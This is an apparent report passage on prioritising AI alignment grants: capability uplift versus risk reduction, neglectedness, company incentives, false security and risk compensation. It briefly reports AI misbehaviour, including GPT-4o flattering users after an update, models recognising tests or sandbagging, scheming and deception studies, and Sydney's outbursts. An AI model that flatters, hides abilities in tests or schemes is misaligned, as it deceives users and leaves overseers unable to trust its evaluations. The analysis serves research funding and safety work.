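The better argument for a strict rule is that people judge their own work generously. A reader of *A note about differential technological development*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that most ways in which research might help alignment lie in the future, so a motivated person can reach any conclusion about whether a project is good on balance. Researchers will usually conclude that theirs is. A rule against all capability uplift leaves less room for this,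 because the researcher has to defend only the claim that the project adds none, and can test part of that claim by experiment. The agency can get its estimates from people who don't benefit from the grant, so it has less need for a rule that rejects projects like B.

### Whether a better ratio is enough

People who work on AI safety have argued about the ratio mostly as a guide to their own careers. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short LessWrong post, opposes sorting techniques into "alignment" and "capabilities". It counts RLHF as both, and objects that RLHF speeds up AI too much for the safety it provides. It argues that RLHF helps a lot with the alignment companies need to sell a product, but little with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

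The author also predicts that people who join an AI company to work on alignment will, by default, look for a topic with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a topic whose ratio is just good enough to describe favourably to their friends. People who have many ideas and readily drop the bad ones should do better. This is sensible advice, but researchers also have limited time. When choosing between topics, they should apply the money rule with years of work in place of dollars, or they may spend a career on projects like E.

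Some critics reply that a better ratio does not prevent a catastrophe if the world still does too little alignment research. A reader of the post suggested looking at how a project changes the research still needed for a good outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will become dangerous after another 1,000 units of capability research, and that people need 600 more units of alignment research before then. The rest of the world produces one unit of alignment research for every two of capability research, so it will have produced only 500 by then. A new project adds 10 units of each, which is twice the world's ratio. Because the project does 10 of the 1,000 units of capability research, the rest of the world does only 990 and produces 495 units of alignment research. The project therefore raises the total from 500 to 505, which is still below the 600 needed.

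In general, a project that adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capability changes the final total to

*a* + *r* × (*C* − *c*)

where *C* is the capability research left before the danger arrives and *r* is the amount of alignment research that others do for each unit of capability research. The project raises the total whenever *a* ÷ *c* is greater than *r*. The quantity *r* × *c* is alignment work that others no longer have time to finish, and it corresponds to λ times the uplift in the agency's formula.

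The critics are right that a favourable ratio guarantees nothing. In the example, it would take 20 such projects to reach 600 units. But nobody knows that the requirement is 600, and if it were 502, one project would be enough. The agency already includes this small chance of meeting the requirement when it estimates risk reduction in points per million, so the objection is no reason to reject the project. If the agency were confident that the gap was far too wide to close, the project would earn almost no points, and money spent on delaying dangerous systems might do more.

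Another reader of Soares's post objected that alignment is not like a vaccine that makes all AI beneficial, because other companies and countries would still have to apply it. The estimate of adoption covers this, as long as the agency considers the least careful developers as well as the ones it knows.

An hour of uplift may also do more harm for some kinds of AI than for others. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that someone who considers large language models the safest route to superintelligence could reasonably work to improve them, because this makes less safe kinds of AI less likely to get there first. The post illustrates this with percentages that its author calls arbitrary. An agency that accepted the argument would need a separate λ for each kind of system, and some of these might be negative. The argument is risky for a funder to rely on, because anyone building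 a language model has an interest in believing it.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

The calculation with 600 units assumes that one unit of alignment research is as good as another. Soares disputes this, so he rejects the claim that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than it advances capability. He thinks some work has to be done in sequence, which means extra researchers can't make up for lost years.

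He illustrates the point with a simplified model in which aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Different people can work on the four problems at the same time, so alignment takes at least 25 years.

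If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the problems that take 25 years. A project that completes all 900 years of the shareable work but brings AGI forward by two years has a ratio that looks excellent, because it does nine-tenths of the research in exchange for a small acceleration. But it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year problems, so alignment fails.

Soares's rule of thumb is that observing how current systems behave is easy to divide among many researchers, while developing the right concepts and theory is not. He thinks fields such as quantum physics sometimes needed a new generation of researchers, trained on the old ideas but young enough to replace those ideas. If alignment needs several such rounds, a surge of money and talent in the last few years before AGI will not be enough. He says his real view is more complicated than the model. He also supports some theoretical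 research that might advance capability, as long as researchers are careful about publishing results that could speed up AI.

One LessWrong reader asked Soares to quantify the loss, since almost everything people do slightly affects when AI arrives and other effects often matter more. Another argued that researchers may have to do the shareable work before they can tell which sequential problems are worth pursuing. The same reader pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can often work faster with more people, as they have in wartime. A defender of the post replied that alignment was not yet a well-defined engineering problem.

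The most important objection was that practical alignment methods might be enough without a complete general theory. People could align each generation of AI well enough for it to help align the next. This would work only if alignment stayed ahead of capability at every stage, which would probably require developers to agree not to build systems they can't align.

The agency can include Soares's argument in λ instead of treating it as a separate veto. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sequential work needs 25 more years, that failing to finish it means catastrophe, and that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 35 years from now. Each year of acceleration then cuts the chance of finishing in time by 3.3 percentage points. That gives a λ of about 3.8, and only projects A and E have higher ratios. If the agency gives this scenario a 10% chance and otherwise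 puts λ at 0.25, the average is about 0.6, which is still high enough to rule out D.

The result depends heavily on when AGI is expected to arrive. If it is almost certain to arrive within ten years, the same model gives a λ of zero, because nobody could finish 25 years of sequential work in either case. Soares wrote in 2022 that his median forecast was already shorter than "decades", but that he expected more time in the futures where things go well. Those are the futures where an extra year could matter, so a funder should give them more weight than their overall probability suggests.

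Soares's model also leaves out research that AI systems might do. If they can work through a long chain of ideas faster than people, 25 years of sequential thinking might fit into far fewer calendar years. But they may speed up capability research just as much, in which case alignment would gain nothing relative to the deadline.

The agency's deception proposal is shareable work by Soares's rule of thumb, because many teams can build small deceptive models at the same time. That makes it worth less if the sequential problems turn out to be the bottleneck. It could still be worth funding, because it probably uses up very little of the time those problems need.

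## Neglectedness and work that companies would do anyway

The figures for the five invented projects assume that nobody else would do the same research. But the instruction-following team would work alongside hundreds of company staff, which could make a grant less valuable in two ways. Earlier researchers may have already made the easy discoveries, so another $1 million would buy less progress (*diminishing returns*). Or a company may be about to do the work the agency is paying for, so the grant would *displace* the company's work and change little.

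People call work "neglected" when few researchers are in its field or when nobody else would do it, but the two don't always go together. A crowded field can include a project that nobody else would do, and a company might plan to start a project next month in a field with only ten researchers.

### Diminishing returns

Foundations often compare problems by importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how far extra resources would help) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already gets). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned these into three fractions, as the forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* explains:

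good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar. As an invented example, suppose that solving a problem completely would remove 1,000 points of risk, or 10 points for each percent solved, and that a 1% increase in resources solves another 0.1% of the problem. In a field with $10 million, an extra $1 million is a 10% increase and removes 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10 points. In a field with $100 million, the same $1 million is a 1% increase and removes 1 point.

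That tenfold gap depends on an assumption, which is that a given percentage increase in resources always achieves the same amount. Benefits then grow with the logarithm of resources:

benefit = *k* × ln(*R*)

Here *R* is the money invested in the field so far and *k* measures how promising the field is. One more dollar adds about *k* ÷ *R*, so it adds ten times as much to a $10 million field as to a $100 million field with the same *k*.

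Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that many research fields roughly follow a pattern in which each batch of solved problems costs several times as much as the last. This happens if researchers solve the cheaper problems first, because the problems in a field may vary in cost from thousands of dollars to billions, while their benefits vary less. He cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. American drug approvals show a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt said other causes may contribute.

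The model is least reliable for very new and very mature fields. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study in which Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of leading contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in young ones the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total. If benefits follow a square root, a dollar in the $10 million field does only about three times as much as one in the $100 million field. Research on deceptive AI is young, so the agency should not take the factor of ten for granted.

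The advantage also shrinks as other funders add money. On the logarithmic model, adding $1 million to a $10 million field advances it by about 0.095*k*. Once others have brought the total to $100 million, the field is only about 0.01*k* further ahead than it would have been without the grant. Foundation funding for AI safety more than tripled in a year, so a grant to a neglected topic may have to produce results quickly.

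Hendrycks and a co-author applied the three factors to alignment research, giving each topic one to three dots for each factor. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power got three for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Adversarial robustness got the same scores for importance and tractability, but only one dot for neglectedness because many researchers already worked on it. Adding up the dots would be a mistake. *Evaluation Frameworks* points out that the three factors matter only as a guide to what extra effort would achieve. The dots also don't show whether a field with three for neglectedness has a third as many researchers as a field with one, or a thirtieth. Hendrycks and the co-author discussed each topic's effect on general capability under a separate heading, since none of the three factors covers it.

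### Displacement

Project D in the invented table costs $10 million, removes 40 points of risk and speeds up AI by 80 hours. If companies would do 90% of the work anyway, the grant is responsible for only 4 points and 8 hours. The ratio of risk reduction to speed-up is 0.5 points per hour in both cases. But at a λ of 0.25 points per hour, net risk reduction per million dollars falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and D drops from third place to last.

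The ratio cannot register this loss because displacement shrinks its top and bottom equally. An agency therefore has to account for neglectedness separately:

net value per $m = counterfactual share × (risk reduction − λ × capability uplift) ÷ cost in $m

The formula assumes that companies would duplicate the project's benefits and harms to the same extent, but they may not. A company might develop the part of project D that improves its product and skip the tests that make the product safer, or do the reverse.

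| What companies would do without the grant | Points due to the grant | Hours due to the grant | Ratio | Net points per $m, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% of everything | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 90% of the speed-up, half the risk reduction | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Half the speed-up, 90% of the risk reduction | 4 | 40 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

The grant keeps most of its value in the third row, because the acceleration would have happened anyway, but it does harm in the last row. When a project has large effects of both kinds, the agency should estimate a counterfactual share for each.

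When a grant displaces a company's own spending, the company can also use the money it saves for something else. If it saves $9 million on project D and puts all of it into capability research, the rate derived earlier from Gan's model (six minutes per $1 million) implies a speed-up of just under an hour. That would add about 0.2 points of risk, a tenth of the 2-point reduction that the grant still achieves. If the company spends the money on other safety work instead, the grant does more good than it appears to.

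### Why companies underinvest in reducing risk

Guest and colleagues give three reasons to expect companies to neglect risk reduction more than usefulness:

- *Competition.* A company that spends heavily on preventing catastrophe has less left for keeping up with its rivals.
- *Visibility.* Customers notice within days if a chatbot gets more helpful, and standard tests confirm it. A fall in the chance of a rare disaster is much harder to observe, so staff find it harder to know whether they are making progress.
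- *Externalities.* A company keeps much of the profit from its AI systems, but other people would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the last effect could be. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $20 million. Society would see a net gain of $450 million, but the company would take a net loss of $30 million. Guest and colleagues did not try to measure how much of the harm real AI companies would bear.

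Other incentives have the opposite effect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked at three: safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations and make its products more useful. All three give companies a reason to do the work in the agency's instruction-following proposal, since a chatbot that follows instructions embarrasses its maker less often, is less likely to produce illegal content and attracts more customers.

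Companies have little incentive to fund the deception proposal. Few customers would notice the research, and news that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model might alarm the public. The results could encourage new regulation, and a court might more readily find the company negligent if it already knew about a flaw. The test models are also simpler than commercial ones, so engineers would learn less from them about improving products.

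However, incentives don't fully determine which research companies do, since researchers at Anthropic pioneered this kind of work in spite of them. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and founders out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow.

Companies also differ widely in their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, while OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and greater use of outside testing. These grades cover safety practices in general and are weak evidence about research budgets, but they suggest that a method OpenAI would develop and use anyway might never reach Mistral unless somebody publishes it.

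### What companies publish

Delaney and colleagues also searched for research on developing AI safely that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best. They then used their analysis of incentives to predict where companies would do more.

| Research area | Papers | Share | Prediction in 2024 |
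|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little growth |
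| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Little growth |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

*Safety by design* means looking for kinds of AI that are inherently safer than today's, for example because mathematicians can prove things about their behaviour. *Multi-agent safety* deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, such as collusion between pricing programs. *Control* means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it is misaligned.

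A company with a zero in the table may still have done relevant work. Google DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the search missed it because the papers' titles lacked the right keywords. Companies also hold back research because it might help attackers, as with robustness papers, or competitors, as with papers on techniques that improve products. *IAPS*, a LessWrong post named after the institute that published the study, adds that counting papers ignores their quality.

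Since then, companies have moved into several of the neglected areas. Arb Research's 2025 review names staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the people testing models for *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims while pretending to cooperate. People from both companies also study how to spot scheming in a model's written reasoning, which is close to control research. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind work on detecting lies. Companies have moved less into multi-agent safety, though the review lists Google DeepMind among the funders of that work. For provable safety guarantees, it names government programmes, nonprofits and academics, but nobody from the three companies.

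So the gap has narrowed most for deception, where Delaney and colleagues had expected little growth in the closely related work on model organisms. This weakens the case for the deception proposal, because the agency can no longer assume that companies won't do such research. The agency should ask the team which company projects resemble theirs.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability accounted for 761 of them, while control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together accounted for 28, or 1.3%. Companies often publish on their own websites, so a count of conference papers misses some of their work on these topics. The count is therefore better evidence that few academics work on them than that few people do.

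Another gap is research on what happens after models are released. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies with 795 from six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses.

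### When neglect is a warning

A field may have little money because well-informed funders looked at it and found it unpromising. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers the extreme case in which all funders share the same values, know the same facts and seek the greatest benefit per dollar. They would move money from worse fields to better ones until an extra dollar did equal good in every field they funded, large or small. An extra dollar would do less good in the fields with no money.

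Real funders are less consistent, so the truth is in between. Suppose two fields look equally promising to the agency, but one has $10 million and the other has $100 million. If the larger field attracted its money because it really is five times as promising, a dollar in the smaller field achieves only twice as much as a dollar in the larger one, rather than ten times as much.

It therefore matters why a field is neglected. The post recommends looking for causes that other funders undervalue because their values differ from one's own. Companies fit that description well. If they ignore a project because the harm it would prevent falls on strangers, their lack of interest is not evidence about whether the research would work. It is more worrying when a foundation with the same goals as the agency turns a project down, and the agency should ask for its reasons.

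Sometimes an area is neglected because its own researchers have lost confidence in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was once a leading supporter of *agent foundations*, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically. Delaney and colleagues report that the institute moved away from this work because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. A funder that looked only at the shrinking budget would see an opportunity and miss the reason for the decline.

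In other cases, work is neglected because an obstacle prevents people from doing it. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports needed to study how AI behaves in use. A grant for such research may achieve little until a company or regulator makes the data available.

The post also questions whether returns diminish. A business whose unit costs fall as it grows will keep expanding until they stop falling, but donors may never notice a charity in the same position. A new research field might similarly need several teams and shared tools before it produces much. A commenter replied that studies of research and development do find diminishing returns. The author answered that those studies measure percentage rather than absolute gains. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s,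 but each researcher added about 58,000 times as many transistors a year.

For catastrophic risk, the percentage view is more cautious. If each breakthrough halves the remaining risk, the first cuts a 10% risk by 5 percentage points and the second by 2.5. Returns measured in percentage points would then diminish even if breakthroughs never became harder to make. The argument that new fields need a minimum size is stronger, and it favours one grant large enough to establish a team over several that are too small to do so.

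### Counting neglectedness twice

An agency can easily give neglectedness too much weight by counting it twice. Suppose it estimates that the deception project would remove 30 points of risk, then multiplies by ten because the field is a tenth the size of its rival. The result, 300 points, is wrong because the 30 points were already an estimate of what the project would achieve in the field as it stands. Field size is a substitute for such an estimate when the agency doesn't have one.

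Expert scores can cause the same error. In the expert survey described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues defined tractability by asking what another $10 million would achieve. A respondent who thought a field was already well funded should have given it a low score. Multiplying that score by neglectedness would penalise the field again. The three-part formula avoids this double-counting only because it defines tractability as the progress from a *percentage* increase in resources.

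Adjusting for both diminishing returns and displacement can also count the same effect twice. If the agency uses the logarithmic model and allows for the field's future growth, it has already counted the chance that others will make the same discovery later. It should then use the counterfactual share only for changes that the grant itself causes, such as a company cancelling a similar project.

### Grants that attract other money

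A grant can also lead others to spend more. Delaney and colleagues found no particular reason for companies to avoid control research, so they predicted that companies would take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising. Companies have since taken up closely related work, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that outside research was the cause.

This effect could change a ranking. The hypothetical project A costs $2 million and has a net value of 3.75 points at a λ of 0.25. If it also has a 10% chance of persuading companies to spend an extra $20 million on similar work, at half its value per dollar, that adds about 1.9 points on average. Project A's score then rises from 1.88 to 2.81 points per million dollars, just ahead of project B at 2.75. But if the companies would take the $20 million from other safety research that is equally good, project A gains no extra points.

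The same caution applies to joint funds. Without the British government's Alignment Project, OpenAI might have given its £5.6 million to other alignment researchers. The agency should credit itself only with attracting money that would otherwise have gone to something less valuable.

Joint research makes it even harder to separate outside work from company work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 107 safety papers with at least one author from Google DeepMind, but the company led only 42 of them. Its staff often advise or write with researchers elsewhere. A grant to a university team may therefore draw on a company expert's time, or pay for work the expert would have done anyway.

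In some areas, outside research is valuable even if companies already do a lot of their own. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have a reason to design safety tests that their own models will pass, and that testing firms they pay may be lenient to win business. A publicly funded test of the same ability would be an independent check, so the agency should not dismiss it as a duplicate.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

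AE Studio, a software consultancy, has based its alignment research programme on neglectedness. It originally put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, but later decided that advanced AI was arriving too soon for that plan and set up an alignment team to pursue ideas that others had overlooked.

AE Studio began with a list of ten. They included copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, training AI on signals from people's brains, and building systems whose safety can be proved. Its argument for trying many ideas was a simple calculation. If there are 100 neglected approaches, each with an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is

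1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 approaches it is more than 99%.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each approach has a 0.1% chance of being crucial instead of 1%, the result for 100 approaches falls from 63% to about 10%. The approaches may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them can work, perhaps because advanced AI is too unlike the brain, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one is crucial drops to 43%. The calculation also leaves out cost. At a hypothetical $5 million each, 100 approaches would cost $500 million, and the agency would have to ask what that sum could achieve in better-known fields.

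AE Studio suggested that its ideas were neglected because alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science and see little of the latest work on the brain. It also thought they might confuse learning from the brain with assuming that advanced AI will resemble it. If so, the neglect is only weak evidence of whether the ideas are good. AE Studio's case for provably safe systems was weaker on this point. It argued that they deserved more funding because they might be uncompetitive, but that is also a reason to expect companies not to adopt them. Provable safety has since become less neglected, with £59 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

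Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Arb Research's survey, estimates that the programme has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff, compared with more than 500 working on adjusting models by optimising their outputs. On the logarithmic model, one more researcher would contribute about 33 times as much to the smaller effort if the two were equally promising, so the smaller effort could be a thirty-third as promising and still be an equally good use of that person's time.

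But neglected research can still speed up AI. AE Studio is now looking for alignment methods that also make models more capable. It expects AI systems to keep changing after release, and argues that further improvement will remove safeguards that limit a model's capabilities but keep those that add to them. Such methods would be more likely to be adopted, but would have a worse ratio of risk reduction to capability uplift.

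Suppose a project has two hypothetical versions, each of which would remove 20 points of risk if every company adopted it. The first does nothing for capability, so its chance of adoption is 30%. It removes 6 points on average and speeds up AI by an hour. The second improves the product, so its chance of adoption is 90%. It removes 18 points on average and speeds up AI by 40 hours. The second is better only if λ is below about 0.31. Companies would also have more reason to develop the second version themselves once they noticed it, so its counterfactual share would probably be lower.

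AE Studio also offers its research to American defence and intelligence agencies, whose purchasing marketplaces have rated some of it "Awardable". The rating is not a contract, but before making a grant, a public-interest funder should check whether one of those agencies is about to pay for the same project.

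## Ways alignment research can raise risk

A project can raise risk even if it adds nothing to AI capability. The agency's formula for net risk reduction includes this as "any other expected harm", which was zero for all five invented projects. Guest and colleagues describe three such harms. Alignment research can make people too confident that an AI system is safe. It can make release profitable for a company while the system is still too dangerous for everyone else. It can also give a malicious developer a system that reliably follows its orders. Other researchers have studied whether competitors respond to safer technology by taking more risk.

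Guest and colleagues expect that governments and funders can limit these harms enough for alignment research to remain very beneficial. The size of each harm depends on the project and on who uses the results.

### False security

*False security* is a mistaken belief that an AI system, or AI in general, carries little risk. It does harm when somebody acts on it, for example by releasing a model they would otherwise have held back.

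A system can look aligned when it isn't. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that people trained to grasp objects by judging its attempts on camera. The robot placed its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The model flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged that none of its release tests had specifically measured flattery.

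Users caught that fault quickly because flattery shows up in ordinary conversation. A model that hid a dangerous ability would be much harder to catch. In 2023 Guest and colleagues called this kind of deception hypothetical, but researchers have since reported models that recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that models can also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in a test to hide what they can do.

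Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a company believes its test catches 19 of them. It would then expect one of the 81 models that pass, or about 1.2%, to be dangerous. If some models recognise the test and it catches only 10, then 10 of the 90 that pass are dangerous, or about 11%. The weaker test is still better than none, because it stops half the dangerous models. But it does harm if the company releases models that it would have held back had it known the risk was 11%.

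The agency's deception proposal could reduce this problem or make it worse. If the team's detectors work only on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, finding no deception in a commercial model may be falsely reassuring. But if the team shows that existing detectors fail, developers will have less reason to trust those detectors.

A method that works well today but fails on later systems can also create false security. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been lucky with Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make it better behaved. Its outbursts did little harm and drew attention to misalignment, but if Sydney had been polite, people might have thought the problem was solved. This is a reason to value warnings, but it gives a funder little guidance, because companies repair embarrassing faults anyway and refusing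 to fund the repairs will preserve few warnings.

A narrow fix can mislead people in a similar way. Guest and colleagues imagine a model that developers have trained not to advise on using viruses as weapons, but that still advises on using other pathogens. If the people deciding whether to release it hear only that it is "safe against bioterrorism", they may stop looking for the remaining risks.

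Companies can also encourage a false sense of security on purpose. Work that only looks like safety research may improve a company's reputation, or help it avoid regulation and boycotts. Outsiders can't distinguish it from good work, which makes good work harder to reward. Companies can use benchmarks to present capability gains as safety progress, since about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked general capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports that major AI companies often present benchmark results as signs of safety progress when they release models, though such tests miss harms that build up over a long conversation. It proposes measuring what malicious tasks a person can accomplish with a model's help. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that the field overlooks methods that safety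 engineers have developed over decades.

A false sense of security is most likely when failures are rare or hidden and when the people judging a system want to release it. Outside auditors help with this conflict of interest because they have less to gain from a favourable verdict. Guest and colleagues suggest that government agencies pay independent experts to assess companies' safety claims in public.

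Some mistakes will get through, so it matters whether a developer can undo a release. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model because it ran on OpenAI's own computers, but a company that lets people download a model can't recall the copies they already have.

### The dangerous valley

Even a company that knows the risk exactly, and so has no false sense of security, may release a system that is too dangerous for society, because other people would bear most of the damage. Guest and colleagues call this the *dangerous valley* problem. Even a selfish company would not release a very unsafe system, because it would lose by doing so, and a very safe system does little harm. Between these are systems whose release is good for the company and bad for everyone else.

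Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 from releasing a system and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Society as a whole gains 20 and would lose 2,000.

developer's expected gain = 10 − 100 × probability of catastrophe

society's expected gain = 20 − 2,000 × probability of catastrophe

The developer releases the system if the probability is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 1%.

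| Probability of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 9% | 1 | Yes | −160 |
| 5% | 5 | Yes | −80 |
| 2% | 8 | Yes | −20 |
| 0.5% | 9.5 | Yes | 10 |

An alignment project that cuts the probability that a system causes harm from 15% to 5% makes the system much safer but leaves society 80 units worse off, because the developer now releases it. Another project that cuts the probability from 5% to 2% leaves society 60 units better off, although releasing the system still does society more harm than good.

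The same method can therefore help or harm society, depending on how dangerous the system is to begin with. A method that removes two-thirds of the danger leaves society 80 worse off if the probability of harm starts at 15%, and 80 better off if it starts at 6%. If it starts at 45%, the method changes nothing, because the developer withholds the system with or without it.

This assumes that the developer would hold back a system with a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it would release the system anyway, the expected value to society is −280 without the project, and cutting the probability to 5% raises that by 200. An agency unsure what the developer would do can weight the two cases by their probability. With these numbers, the project does more good than harm on average if the chance that the developer would release the system anyway is above about 29%.

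*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives some reason to think the chance is high. It models firms competing to build AGI. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If AI companies are already in that position, they are not holding back unsafe systems, so the valley is a weak argument against making those systems safer.

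The valley is wide when a company keeps much of the profit and bears little of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. The incentive is stronger when customers bear some of the costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a company that sells access to its model to other businesses, which bear costs when the model causes trouble. The company can therefore charge them more for a safer model, and competition between these businesses generally leads it to invest more in safety. This result assumes an industry without major disruption, and it is less reassuring about catastrophes that would mostly hurt people who aren't customers.

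Governments can change a developer's incentives through liability law. In the example, making the developer bear 1,000 of the damage instead of 100 would lower its release threshold to 1% and close the valley. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to make it pay. Guest and colleagues also mention a "windfall clause", under which developers share profits above some very high level. If the developer in the example kept only half its gain, it would release the system only if the risk were below 5%.

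A licence deals with the problem more directly, because a regulator can apply society's threshold of 1% instead of the developer's. This works only if the regulator can estimate the probability and withstand pressure to approve. Regulators, other researchers and the public can all push a system into the valley if they accept too much risk. The decision may also have to come before release, because a very capable model could be dangerous while a company is still training it.

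Guest and colleagues also recommend limiting how many organisations can release a high-risk system, for example by controlling access to large computing clusters or protecting models from theft. Suppose five companies can each build a similar system, and each has an independent 10% chance of underestimating the danger so badly that it releases it. The chance that at least one company does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

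### When safer technology makes competitors bolder

*Risk compensation* occurs when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, drivers may go faster when they wear seatbelts, and cyclists may take more chances in a helmet. It differs from *moral hazard*, where people take more risk because somebody else will pay for the damage. Risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safety device's benefit, but competition can strengthen the effect.

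Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues model what they call the *safety-performance tradeoff* in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on an interactive version, explains that companies in the model compete to build the best AI system. At any given state of knowledge, a company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, so each company can either keep its performance the same and face less risk, or try to build a more capable system.

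As an invented example, suppose companies let their AI agents work for 10 hours without a human check, and each hour adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, for a total of 2%. A new monitoring method halves the risk added by each hour. If the companies change nothing else, the total falls to 1%. But if they are willing to accept a 2% risk and fear that a rival will let its agents run longer, they may extend the limit to 20 hours, which brings the total back to 2%.

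Compensation stops at what Trager and colleagues call the *performance boundary*, the level beyond which further performance is prohibitively costly. If agents gain nothing from working alone for more than 14 hours, the companies will stop there and the risk will be 1.4%. A weaker method that made each hour only a quarter less dangerous would let agents work for about 13 hours at the old risk of 2%, so the risk would not fall. Small safety improvements may therefore not reduce risk until together they are large enough for companies to reach the boundary.

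Reckless companies are already at the boundary. If they had been running agents for 14 hours from the start, at a risk of 2.8%, the same halving would cut that to 1.4%, because they would not compensate by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. This matches the result for the valley, where cutting the danger was most valuable if the developer was going to release the system anyway.

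In Modeling Cooperation's model of an AI race, a safety improvement can even leave total risk higher than before. The group considers this very unlikely in practice, because it requires the improvement to work at every level of performance and a particular formula to determine who wins the race. The model also leaves out the possibility that safer technology encourages researchers to push the limits of performance further, in which case even reckless companies could offset some of the safety gain.

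*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies similar reasoning to rival states. If the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer will lose some of their benefit to risk compensation, or even backfire. A state that is behind its rival will usually wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology, unless the two are bitter enemies and it is close enough to have a chance of winning by cutting corners on safety.

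A rule can replace the performance boundary. If a regulator in the example limited agents to 10 hours without a check, the companies could not let them run longer, so every improvement in monitoring would lower the risk. The agency should therefore expect a safety method to reduce risk more where such limits exist.

### Safety research in a race

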